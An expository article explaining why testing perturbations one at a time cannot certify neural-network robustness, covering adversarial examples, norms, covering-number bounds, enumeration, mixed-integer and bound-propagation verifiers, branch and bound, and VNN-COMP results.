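# Why exhaustive checking cannot certify neural networks on continuous inputs, and how randomised smoothing replaces it

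## What a robustness certificate has to prove

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same prediction for every input in a stated region around a given one. Researchers sought such proofs because a change too small to notice can alter the prediction of a neural network that does very well on ordinary test data. Testing can find such changes but cannot rule them out, because an input made of continuous numbers has infinitely many near neighbours. One approach therefore tries to prove that the prediction is constant across the region by analysing the network itself. Another, randomised smoothing, aims to prove the same property for a different classifier, which averages the network's predictions over random noise.

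Here, a classifier is a function f that takes a vector x of d numbers, called features, and returns one class from a fixed list. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the features are the red, green and blue intensities of each pixel, so d is 150,528. For a medical record, they might be blood pressure, age and a dozen laboratory values. Most networks compute a score for each class and return the class with the highest score. The scores usually change smoothly as x changes, but the predicted class stays the same until x crosses the decision boundary, which is the set of points where the two highest scores are tied.

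Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed how close that boundary can lie. They started from images that a network classified correctly and used an optimisation procedure to search for a small change to each image that would change its predicted class. For every network and every sample they tried, they found one that a person could hardly see. In one set of pictures, AlexNet classified altered images of various objects as ostriches. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on pixels scaled to 0–1, or under two of the 255 intensity levels. They named these altered inputs adversarial examples. The perturbation is the vector δ that an attacker adds to x to get x + δ.

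A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the class that the network GoogLeNet assigned to an image by moving each feature by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network's conversion to real numbers. They argued that this is a defect because a camera that stores 8 bits per pixel discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to differences below that precision. More recently, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, misled current commercial vision-language models with subtly altered images and described the robustness of visual systems as "largely unsolved".

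### Measuring a small change

A proof needs an exact definition of "small", which usually comes from a norm, a rule that assigns a length to δ. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. The inputs within distance r of x form a ball of radius r, even if the shape isn't round. With two features, the ℓ2 ball is a disc and the ℓ∞ ball is a square. An ℓ2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, which the attacker can concentrate in a few features or spread over many, while an ℓ∞ limit lets every feature change by the full amount at once.

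*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) works out what an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows when pixels are scaled to 0–1. A perturbation of that size could change one pixel by 255 levels, from black to white, or change ten pixels by 80 levels each, 100 by 25, or 1,000 by 8. Spread evenly over all 150,528 features of the photograph above, it would change each one by about two thirds of a level.

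A certified radius means little unless the reader knows its norm, because radii in ℓ2 and ℓ∞ are not interchangeable. A common test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images with 3,072 features each, allows an ℓ∞ change of 8/255, or about 0.03. A perturbation that changes every feature by that full amount has an ℓ2 length of 0.03 × √3,072, or roughly 1.7.

### The claim, and why an attack cannot establish it

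With a norm and a radius r fixed, the claim is short:

for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r, f(x + δ) = f(x).

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, state it in this form for the ℓ∞ ball and call it local robustness. The right-hand side is the classifier's own prediction at x, not the true label, so a classifier can be provably constant around an input that it gets wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) emphasise this in *Position*.

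The claim is hard to prove because it covers every δ in the ball. Refuting it takes only one δ that changes the prediction, and anyone can check the refutation by running f on x and x + δ. But a failed attack doesn't prove the claim, because it has tested only some of the points in the ball. It shows at most, as Cohen and colleagues put it, that a specific attack was unable to find an adversarial example.

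Attacks often miss adversarial examples that exist. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the gradient to find the direction of change that increases the classifier's error fastest, takes a step that way, moves the point back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. It therefore depends on the gradient being informative. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that were claimed, without proof, to be secure against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on gradients that were useless to the attacker. The adversarial examples still existed, and attacks designed to work around the useless gradients could get past such defences.

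Attacks have improved a good deal since, but they still misjudge some defences. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines networks that give each real class a dummy partner. During training, the network learns to assign adversarial examples to the dummy partner of their true class. In use, it converts a dummy answer back into the real class. A conventional attack tries only to push the input out of its true class, so the input tends to land in the dummy partner and the network still gives the right answer. AutoAttack, a widely used battery of attacks, measured 58.61% robustness for a leading defence of this type on CIFAR-10 at the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. An attack that steered away from both the true class and its dummy lowered the figure to 29.52%. Yu and colleagues write at one point that AutoAttack "certifies" the higher figure, but it did not do so in the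 sense needed here, since the defence had only about half that robustness.

Random trials are weaker still. Szegedy and colleagues describe adversarial examples as low-probability pockets that are hard to find by sampling around an input, and their experiments on handwritten digits support this. For one small network, perturbations chosen by optimisation, with an average size of 0.065 per pixel, caused an error on every image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, more than four times as large, caused errors on 4.3% of them. A network can therefore withstand heavy random noise even when a much smaller perturbation, in a direction the noise almost never takes, would change its classification.

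### What a verifier may and may not get wrong

A verifier is a procedure that takes a classifier, an input and a radius and tries to prove or disprove the robustness claim. De Palma and colleagues say it can prove robustness, produce a counterexample or be inconclusive. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines a proof method in general as sound if every statement it can prove is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement. A sound verifier therefore never certifies a region that contains a class change, and a complete one certifies every safe region, given enough time.

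A certificate is worth having only if the method behind it is sound, but soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a procedure that always answers "inconclusive" is sound. Completeness alone is not enough either, because a procedure that certifies everything is complete. Useful verifiers that are sound but incomplete fall between these extremes. When one fails to certify a region, either the region contains a class change or the method was too imprecise to show that it does not. Completeness removes that doubt in principle. In practice, as De Palma and colleagues point out, modern verifiers run under a time limit, and a complete method that runs out of time is as inconclusive as an incomplete one.

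Each input has a true distance to the nearest point of another class. Li, Xie and Li (2020) observe in *SoK* that attacks give upper bounds on this distance and verifiers give lower bounds. If an attack finds a class change at distance 2.0, the true distance is at most 2.0. If a sound verifier proves the prediction constant out to 0.5, the true distance is at least 0.5. This proven lower bound is the certified radius R, which may be much smaller than the true distance. In this example, the true distance lies somewhere between 0.5 and 2.0, and a better attack or proof could narrow that range.

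Certified accuracy at radius r measures a classifier's robustness over a whole test set. It is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and whose certified radius is at least r. Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 images, and a verifier certifies 700 of the 1,000 at radius 0.5, including 20 that the classifier gets wrong. The certified accuracy at that radius is 68%, because 680 images are both correct and certified. This excludes the 20 certified mistakes and the 220 correct predictions without a certificate, although some of those 220 may be robust at that radius.

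Papers also report "robust accuracy", which is easy to confuse with certified accuracy. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces the term to accuracy on a test set under PGD with a fixed number of steps, and warns that such figures depend heavily on the attack's settings. A stronger attack can only lower robust accuracy, as happened with the dummy-class defence. Certified accuracy from a sound verifier is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack, for the same classifier, norm and radius.

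### An infinite set that one formula settles

It may look as though infinitely many perturbations put a proof out of reach. They need not, and the simplest classifier shows why. Take two classes and a linear score w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights, one per feature, and b is a constant. The classifier returns the first class when the score is positive and the second when it is negative. Its decision boundary is a flat surface (a line, with two features), and the distance from x to that surface is

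|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂.

Let w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (1, 1). The score is 3 + 4 = 7, so the prediction is the first class. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the distance from x to the decision boundary is 7/5 = 1.4.

Adding δ to x changes the score by w·δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this change is at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, which is 5‖δ‖₂ here, whatever direction δ points in. The new score is therefore at least 7 − 5‖δ‖₂, which is positive whenever ‖δ‖₂ is below 1.4, so the prediction stays the same for every such δ. There is no need to check perturbations one by one, because the largest possible drop in the score has a bound that is easy to compute.

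The result is also exact. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary as a multiple of w: −(7/25) × (3, 4) = (−0.84, −1.12). Its length is 1.4, and it takes x to (0.16, −0.12), where the score is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Any further step in that direction changes the class. So for a linear classifier, dividing the score by the length of w is a sound and complete verifier, which here certifies every radius below 1.4 and supplies a counterexample for every radius above it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, 3 + 4 = 7, so the distance is 7/7 = 1, and the perturbation (−1, −1) reaches the boundary.

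A proof can also show that a classifier is fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues note that if each of d features can change by up to ε (an ℓ∞ limit), a linear score can shift by ε times d times the average size of a weight, so negligible changes to each feature add up as d grows. A similar effect holds for ℓ2 distance. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, note that when a linear classifier's weight vector w points in a random direction, a perturbation of order ‖x‖/√d changes the class. For the photograph with 150,528 features, √d is about 388, so the distance to the boundary is roughly 1/388 of the image's ℓ2 norm. They also prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples at a distance of the same order, and that a single step of gradient descent finds one with high probability. The proof assumes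 a constant number of layers and smooth activation functions, and it covers only untrained networks, so it suggests but does not establish that trained networks are similarly vulnerable.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to extend the linear formula to trained networks. Their algorithm, DeepFool, replaces the network near x with a linear approximation, applies the formula, moves to where the boundary would be if the approximation were exact, and repeats from there until the class changes. On GoogLeNet, the perturbations it found averaged 0.0019 of the image's length, which is fairly close to 1/388, perhaps partly by luck. But the formula, which gives a proof for a linear classifier, gives only an attack when used this way. DeepFool is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, so there may be a smaller one in a direction it never tried.

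A linear classifier has a known decision boundary, but a deep network's layers bend the boundary into a shape for which nobody can write down the distance from x. The guarantee therefore has to come from another method. The obvious candidate is brute force, which would have to check perturbations packed closely enough together to be sure of all the others.

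## Why checking perturbations one at a time fails

A brute-force check runs f on x + δ for a list of perturbations δ in the allowed ball and compares each result with f(x). Even if every result matches, some perturbations remain untested, because the ball contains uncountably many and even an infinitely long list would omit some.

Whether the matches reveal anything about the untested points depends on how quickly the network's scores can vary between tests. Let h(x′) be the score gap at an input x′: the score of the class that f predicts at x, minus the highest score of any other class. The prediction stays the same as long as h is positive. Now take a network with a single feature t between 0 and 1. The tester tries the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and finds h = 1 every time. Perhaps h is 1 everywhere. But the same results would come from

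h(t) = 1 − 40 · max(0, 0.03 − |t − 0.55|),

which equals 1 except between 0.52 and 0.58, where it dips to −0.2 and the class changes. Three ReLU units, the standard components that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, are enough to produce this dip. Testing every hundredth would catch it, but a dip one tenth as wide would fit between the hundredths. For any finite list of tests, there is a network that passes them all and changes class somewhere else. One feature is enough for this to happen, so the size of the input has nothing to do with it.

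### Filling the gaps with a Lipschitz constant

To fall from 1 to 0 and return to 1 between two tests 0.1 apart, h must change at a rate of at least 20 per unit of t. If the tester knows that h never changes faster than 15 per unit of t, the eleven tests do prove that the class is constant, because h cannot drop below 1 − 15 × 0.05 = 0.25 between them.

A Lipschitz constant L limits how steeply h can change, for any number of features: |h(x′) − h(x″)| ≤ L‖x′ − x″‖ for every pair of inputs. If a test finds that h(x′) is positive, it proves that the class is the same at every input within a distance of less than h(x′)/L from x′. Each such test clears a ball around the tested input, and a finite list of tests proves that the class is constant throughout the allowed ball if the cleared balls cover it. The tester has to get L by analysing the network, because no list of tests can rule out a steeper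 stretch between the tested inputs.

The question is then how many tests it takes. Let η be the radius of the largest ball that any test clears. The covering number is the smallest number of balls of radius η that together contain a ball of radius r. Volume gives a lower bound on it. In d dimensions the volume of a ball is its radius to the power d, times a constant that depends only on d. N small balls therefore have a total volume proportional to Nη^d, and they cannot cover the large ball unless this is at least r^d. The constant cancels, which leaves

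N ≥ (r/η)^d.

If each test clears half the allowed radius, r/η is 2. With two features the bound is 4, though the true number is 7 because discs have to overlap to leave no gaps. A 28 × 28 greyscale image of a handwritten digit has 784 features, so the bound is 2^784, or about 10^236. A machine running a billion billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10^35. For the colour photograph with 150,528 features, the bound has more than 45,000 digits.

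Even if each test cleared a ball with 90% of the allowed radius, the digit image would still need at least 7 × 10^35 tests. Changing the norm does not help either. ℓ∞ balls are cubes, which fit together without overlapping, but covering the allowed region still takes exactly 2^d of them when r/η is 2. The one easy case is when h(x)/L is at least r, because a single test at x then clears the whole region. Networks built with a known Lipschitz constant are certified this way.

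The number of tests is still finite. A standard packing argument shows that (1 + 2r/η)^d balls are always enough. Here that bound is 5^784, or about 10^548.

### Digital inputs are finite and still too many

Stored images are discrete, not continuous. An 8-bit pixel has 256 possible levels, so the allowed ball contains a finite number of images. Running f on all of them would be a sound and complete check, with no need for a Lipschitz constant.

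The objection is correct, but there are too many images to check. If each of the 784 pixels can go down one level, stay as it is or go up one level, which is the smallest change an 8-bit format can express, there are 3^784 possible images, or about 10^374. Pixels that are already pure black or white can move only one way, but even if every pixel were like that, there would be 2^784 images. The usual ℓ∞ test on CIFAR-10 allows eight levels in either direction on 3,072 features, which gives up to 17^3,072 images, or about 10^3,780. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presents a verifier that works by enumeration, and it also describes checking every input that a model may receive as infeasible.

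A continuous input has infinitely many possible perturbations, even if it has only one feature, so testing them one at a time proves nothing about the untested ones without a Lipschitz constant. Either a Lipschitz constant or a digital input format makes a finite check possible. That check is still useless for images, because the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of features that can change.

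### What a random sample of perturbations measures

A tester who cannot try every perturbation might draw some at random. If a fraction p of the ball changes the class, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.0003 and 10,000 draws, that chance is about 5%, so a tester who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that p is below 0.0003. At the same confidence, the upper limit on p after n draws without a failure is about 3/n. More draws lower this limit but never bring it to zero, and the robustness claim allows no failures at all.

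The difference between "rare" and "none" matters when there are many features, because the failing fraction can be tiny even when a failing perturbation lies well within the attacker's reach. For example, a flat decision boundary, like that of a linear classifier, might lie at distance r/2 from x, where r is the allowed ℓ2 radius. A perturbation aimed straight at the boundary then changes the class as soon as its length exceeds r/2. The failing perturbations form a cap, the slice of the ball on the far side of the boundary. With two features, the cap takes up about 20% of the disc, so at least one of a handful of random draws would probably land in it.

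With 784 features the cap almost vanishes. Pythagoras' theorem shows that it fits inside a ball of radius (√3/2)r, centred on the point of the boundary nearest to x. Its share of the volume is therefore less than

(√3/2)^784 = (3/4)^392 ≈ 10^−49.

A common and looser estimate, exp(−d/8), gives exp(−98), or about 3 × 10^−43. A random perturbation of length r has a component of about r/√d in any one direction, which is r/28 here. To cross the boundary it needs a component of r/2, which is 14 times the typical size, and the bell curve falls off as exp(−14²/2) = exp(−98). By the tighter estimate, ten billion draws would have less than one chance in 10^39 of hitting the cap. An attack would cross the boundary in one step, because the gradient of a linear score points straight at it.

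Trained networks behave in much the same way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 229 trained models on random perturbations and under attack. One was a ResNet-18, a common image network, trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. For each test image that it classified correctly, they drew 100 random perturbations from the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. The network still chose the right class for 97.64% of them, and for about nine images in ten it did so on at least 99 of the 100. AutoAttack found an adversarial example in the same ball for almost every image, which reduced the network's accuracy to 0.0%.

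### When the fraction is the right target

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) estimate the fraction of inputs that fail in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They choose a probability distribution over inputs, such as the uniform distribution on a ball, and estimate the probability that an input drawn from it violates a stated property, such as the class staying the same. This probability is exactly zero for a network that is robust in the strict sense.

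Counting failures among ordinary random draws takes too long when failures are rare, so Webb and colleagues adapt a technique called multi-level splitting. For perturbations in a ball, it goes as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 perturbations and rank them by score gap.
2. Keep the tenth with the smallest gaps, which are the closest to changing class, and note the largest gap among them as the current level.
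3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy by a random walk that rejects any step out of the ball or back above the current level.
4. Repeat from the ranking until the level reaches zero, where the class changes.

Each full round multiplies the estimate by one tenth. Estimating a failing fraction of 10^−49 would take about 49 rounds, while plain sampling would need something like 10^49 draws. If the estimate falls below a preset threshold, the procedure stops and returns zero.

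Webb and colleagues tried multi-level splitting on a small network that takes six numbers describing the paths of two cars and predicts whether the cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already settled 500 properties of this network and found that 172 could fail. Even with only six inputs, plain sampling with ten billion draws per property missed 8 of the 172. Multi-level splitting found counterexamples for all 172, typically in about three seconds, against three minutes for plain sampling. It succeeded because the ranking steers the search towards the boundary, much as an attack does. When it finds no counterexample, the result is still an estimate and not a proof. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that counterexamples may occupy a region whose probability is below the threshold or exactly zero, and that if there is an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter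 more than how common counterexamples are.

Many failures in practice, however, come from sources such as sensor noise, with no adversary choosing the worst perturbation. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. It will almost certainly have some counterexamples, and the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to use. A yes-or-no verifier would return "no" for both a good network and a terrible one, but their failing fractions would differ. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, connects worst-case robustness with security and the failing fraction with safety, where engineers already work with tolerable failure rates. For a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system, for example, they measure the probability of failure per demand. Zhao adds that nobody yet has a rigorous method for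 turning a network's failing fraction into such a figure for the whole system.

The fraction also depends on the distribution of the perturbations. At a larger radius of 0.12, the ordinary ResNet-18 in the PRBench comparison kept the right class on 47% of uniform perturbations but only 31% of Gaussian ones. A safety case that uses the fraction therefore needs evidence about the noise the system will encounter, as well as about the network.

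Later researchers have improved the estimators and made the fraction a target for training. Zhao lists 15 papers from 2019 to 2024 on estimating it and related measures. Some use concentration inequalities, which turn random draws into a confidence bound, and one uses gradients to guide the sampling. In adversarial training, a network learns from the worst perturbations an attack can find. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a compromise between this and ordinary training, in which the network learns to resist most perturbations instead of all.

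More recently, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, proved a lower bound on the fraction of perturbations that leave the class correct. They state it in terms of the distance between two probability distributions, but most of the terms cancel, leaving

correct fraction ≥ 1 − (average loss over the perturbations) / (smallest loss at any misclassified input).

The loss is −log of the probability the network gives the correct class. When the network misclassifies an input, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.0069 would therefore guarantee that at most 1% of perturbations cause a misclassification. A network with finite scores never gives any class a probability of exactly 1, so the average loss stays above zero, and this bound can show that misclassifications are rare but not that there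 are none.

It isn't clear that raising the share of harmless random perturbations needs its own training methods. In the PRBench experiments with ResNet-18, adversarial training with PGD, which targets the worst case, raised that share from 97.64% to 99.63%. It also raised accuracy under AutoAttack from zero to 46.34%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 94.85% to 83.83%. Training on uniform random noise raised the share to 99.12% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than one point, but accuracy under attack stayed at 0.0%.

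Randomised smoothing also runs f on random perturbations, but as Zhao notes, it uses the results to certify a radius for the averaged classifier, not for f.

### Where enumeration works

Enumeration is practical when the input can change in only a few independent ways. Suppose an attacker may change one pixel of a 28 × 28 image to any of the 255 other levels. There are 784 × 255 = 199,920 altered images, and a computer that evaluates a million a second would check them in a fifth of a second. With two pixels there are about 20 billion, which would take five and a half hours, and with three the check would take about 42 years.

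Some useful networks have very few features. The developers of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, used small neural networks to compress a two-gigabyte table of recommended manoeuvres. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, trained similar networks and added a first layer that rounds each number to the nearest value in the table. With 32 distances, 41 directions, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft, rounding leaves 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 possible inputs. One processor core ran the larger of their two networks on all of them in 0.87 seconds.

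For one safety rule, only 60 of those inputs mattered, and checking them took 0.002 seconds. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network's internal calculations, took 171 seconds on the same rule. Enumeration also runs the program that the aircraft would use, so it accounts for the computer's rounding errors, whereas many verifiers assume ideal arithmetic and can be wrong about those errors. Its guarantee covers the network with the rounding layer in place. Without that layer, the original network could still give a dangerous recommendation between the tested values. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) extended the approach from single recommendations to whole encounters by rounding the state of the aircraft and working backwards from collisions, and the early prototype failed.

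An image has too many features for this, but some changes to an image depend on only one or two parameters. Rotation depends on a single, continuous angle. If the software fills each pixel of the rotated image by copying the nearest original pixel, a tiny turn usually produces exactly the same picture. The picture changes only at certain critical angles, so one test between each neighbouring pair of critical angles is enough. Pei and colleagues calculated that checking all rotations of a 299 × 299 image by up to two degrees either way requires at most 95,496 tests, whatever the picture shows. Their method needs only the system's outputs, so they could apply it to commercial image-recognition services and to networks whose weights they had. Across twelve safety properties and fifteen systems, it verified an average of 31.7% of the images and found thousands of violations.

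That count depends on copying the nearest pixel. Many programs use bilinear interpolation instead, which blends four neighbouring pixels in proportions that vary continuously with the angle. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that this makes enumeration infeasible.

A grid of tested angles becomes useful again if we can bound how much the image changes between them. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) samples angles across the allowed range and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound how far the image can move, in ℓ2 distance, between neighbouring angles. If every image in between lies within a distance m of a sampled one, a certificate of radius m around each sampled image covers the whole range. The number of angles is manageable because the range has one dimension. Sixty degrees in steps of a hundredth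 of a degree is 6,000 angles, but adding a second parameter with as many steps, such as scale, would raise the total to 36 million combinations. Each certificate still has to cover a ball in all the dimensions of the image, which enumeration cannot do, so *TSS* obtains the certificates by smoothing the classifier.

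## Verifying a whole region by analysing the network

A verifier that has the network's weights can cover infinitely many inputs with finitely many calculations, because the weights give it the network's exact formula. For networks built from ReLU units, this formula is piecewise linear. A ReLU unit is on when the sum it receives is positive, and it then outputs that sum. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, each score is a linear function of the input. The inputs that share an on/off pattern form a flat-sided piece of the region, and finding the lowest score gap on that piece is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently.

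Many units need only one case because z keeps the same sign throughout the allowed region. Such a unit is on for every input there if z is positive, and off if z is negative. Only the undecided units, where z can take either sign, create different patterns, so k of them split the region into at most 2^k pieces.

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = 3 − h1 − h2.

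It returns class A if y is positive and class B otherwise. At the centre, (0, 0), y is 3, so the prediction is class A. The allowed region is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the centre, which is a square. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 range from −2 to 2, so both units are undecided and there are four patterns:

- With both units on, y = 3 − 2x1, which is lowest at x1 = 1, where it equals 1.
- With h1 on and h2 off, y = 3 − x1 − x2, which is lowest at (1, 1), where it equals 1.
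- With h1 off and h2 on, y = 3 − x1 + x2, which is lowest at (1, −1), where it equals 1.
- With both units off, y = 3.

The minimum over the whole square is therefore 1, and the prediction is class A everywhere in it.

### Searching the pieces with a solver

A solver can search for a counterexample without someone listing the patterns first. The verifier writes the network's sums as linear equations, adds the limits on the inputs and the condition for failure (here y ≤ 0), and checks whether any input satisfies them all. Any such input is a counterexample, and if none exists, the robustness claim is true. With more than two classes, the verifier repeats the check for each rival class.

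The ReLU units are the only part that is not linear. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe a standard way to encode them as a mixed-integer programme, which is a linear programme where some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit gets a switch b that is either 0 or 1, and the encoding writes z as h − s, where neither h nor s is negative and

h ≤ M(1 − b), s ≤ Mb.

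M is any upper bound on |z|, such as 2 in the example. Setting b = 0 forces s to be zero, so h = z and the unit is on. Setting b = 1 forces h to be zero, so the unit is off. The solver searches for switch settings that allow a counterexample, and in the worst case it has to try every setting.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) skips most of the settings. It extends the simplex method, a standard technique for linear programmes. It starts from trial values that may violate some of the ReLU rules and repairs the violations one by one. It only occasionally splits a unit into an "on" case and an "off" case.

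Reluplex was tested on 45 networks from the early ACAS Xu prototype. Each had 300 ReLU units, which allows up to 2^300 (about 10^90) patterns of active and inactive units. On every property tested, the number of nested splits stayed well below 300. The running time depended heavily on the radius. For one input, Reluplex proved robustness in 6 seconds at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 but took about four hours at 0.1. For another, it proved robustness at 0.025 in ten minutes and found a counterexample at 0.05 in 24 seconds, so the distance to a class change lies between those two radii.

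### What the NP-completeness result says

Katz and colleagues also claimed that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a given ReLU network satisfies a list of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. That means a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

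Their proof turns a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. In 3-SAT, we have to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause names three variables or their negations, and it holds if at least one of the three is true. Writing true as 1 and false as 0, a single ReLU unit can evaluate a clause with values q1, q2 and q3:

1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3).

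Each clause's output is 1 if any of its three values is 1, and 0 if all are 0. A final unit adds up the n clause outputs, and the total can reach n only if some setting of the variables makes every clause true.

Sälzer and Lange found gaps in the proof and repaired them. A network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the construction has to restrict them to exactly 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues added units for this purpose, but their constraint still allows values such as 0.5. They also had not shown that a counterexample, if one exists, can be written with few enough digits to check quickly, which Sälzer and Lange proved. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, like the small network above.

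NP-completeness describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is usually conjectured, no algorithm can settle every such question in time polynomial in the question's size. A particular network or image may still be easy, and a verifier may not need to examine all 2^k pieces. Sälzer and Lange show that the time is polynomial if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit, however many inputs there are. The time for enumeration grows exponentially with the number of features, while the time for this kind of search grows, at worst, exponentially with the number of undecided units, so the search is a real improvement when a small region leaves most units decided.

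### Bounding the output without a search

A faster approach calculates a range that must contain the output, without searching the pieces. Interval bounds do this one layer at a time, using the lowest and highest values each unit could have. In the example, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2. The lower bound on the output is therefore 3 − 2 − 2 = −1.

This bound is sound, since y never falls below −1, but it can't certify the square because a value of −1 would mean class B. The true minimum is 1. The bound is lower because the calculation allows h1 and h2 to equal 2 at the same input, but h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and h2 only at (1, −1). In a deep network, this kind of error tends to build up from layer to layer.

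Linear relaxation reduces the error by keeping track of how each unit depends on the input. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the graph of the ReLU function is flat up to zero and then rises. A straight line between its two ends is never below it, so

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2, the right-hand side is z/2 + 1, so h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 and h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1. Adding these cancels x2 and gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 3. So y is at least 0.

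That bound is better than −1, but it still doesn't certify the square, because class A requires y to be strictly positive. A verifier that stopped here would return "inconclusive" even though the region is safe by a clear margin. In other layers and networks, a verifier may also need lower bounds on a unit's output. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU graph, so the verifier can use whichever slope gives the best final bound.

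### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines the bounds with a search. The verifier first tries to certify the whole region. If the bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, calculates a new bound for each, and keeps splitting any case it still can't certify.

In the example, suppose the verifier splits on h1. With h1 off, y is 3 − h2, which is at least 1, so this case is finished. With h1 on, the linear relaxation of h2 again gives a lower bound of 0, so the verifier also splits on h2. With both units fixed, the calculation is exact, and y is at least 1 in each case. The proof needs three final cases instead of four. On a large network the reduction can be very large, because finishing a case early avoids every pattern that further splits would have created.

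The verifier can also split the inputs. Suppose it cuts the square in half at x2 = 0. In the upper half, x1 + x2 lies between −1 and 2, and x1 − x2 lies between −2 and 1. The relaxation lines are now closer to the ReLU graph, and they give

y ≥ 3 − (3x1 + x2 + 4)/3 ≥ 3 − 8/3 = 1/3.

The lower half gives the same bound by symmetry, so two cases are enough. Splitting inputs is less practical for images, since halving the range of each of the 784 features would create 2^784 boxes.

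Splitting on units eventually fixes all of them. If the verifier then solves each remaining linear problem exactly, the method is complete, given enough time.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The best public evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every tool on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost and a time limit for each problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a graphics processor to calculate linear bounds, tunes them by gradient ascent and then applies branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

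These problems vary a great deal. The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN on four of the 24 sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| Small image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 25 | 127 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |

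The ACAS Xu problems originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per problem. Splitting accounts for much of this success. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack and then calculates linear bounds without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139 safe cases.

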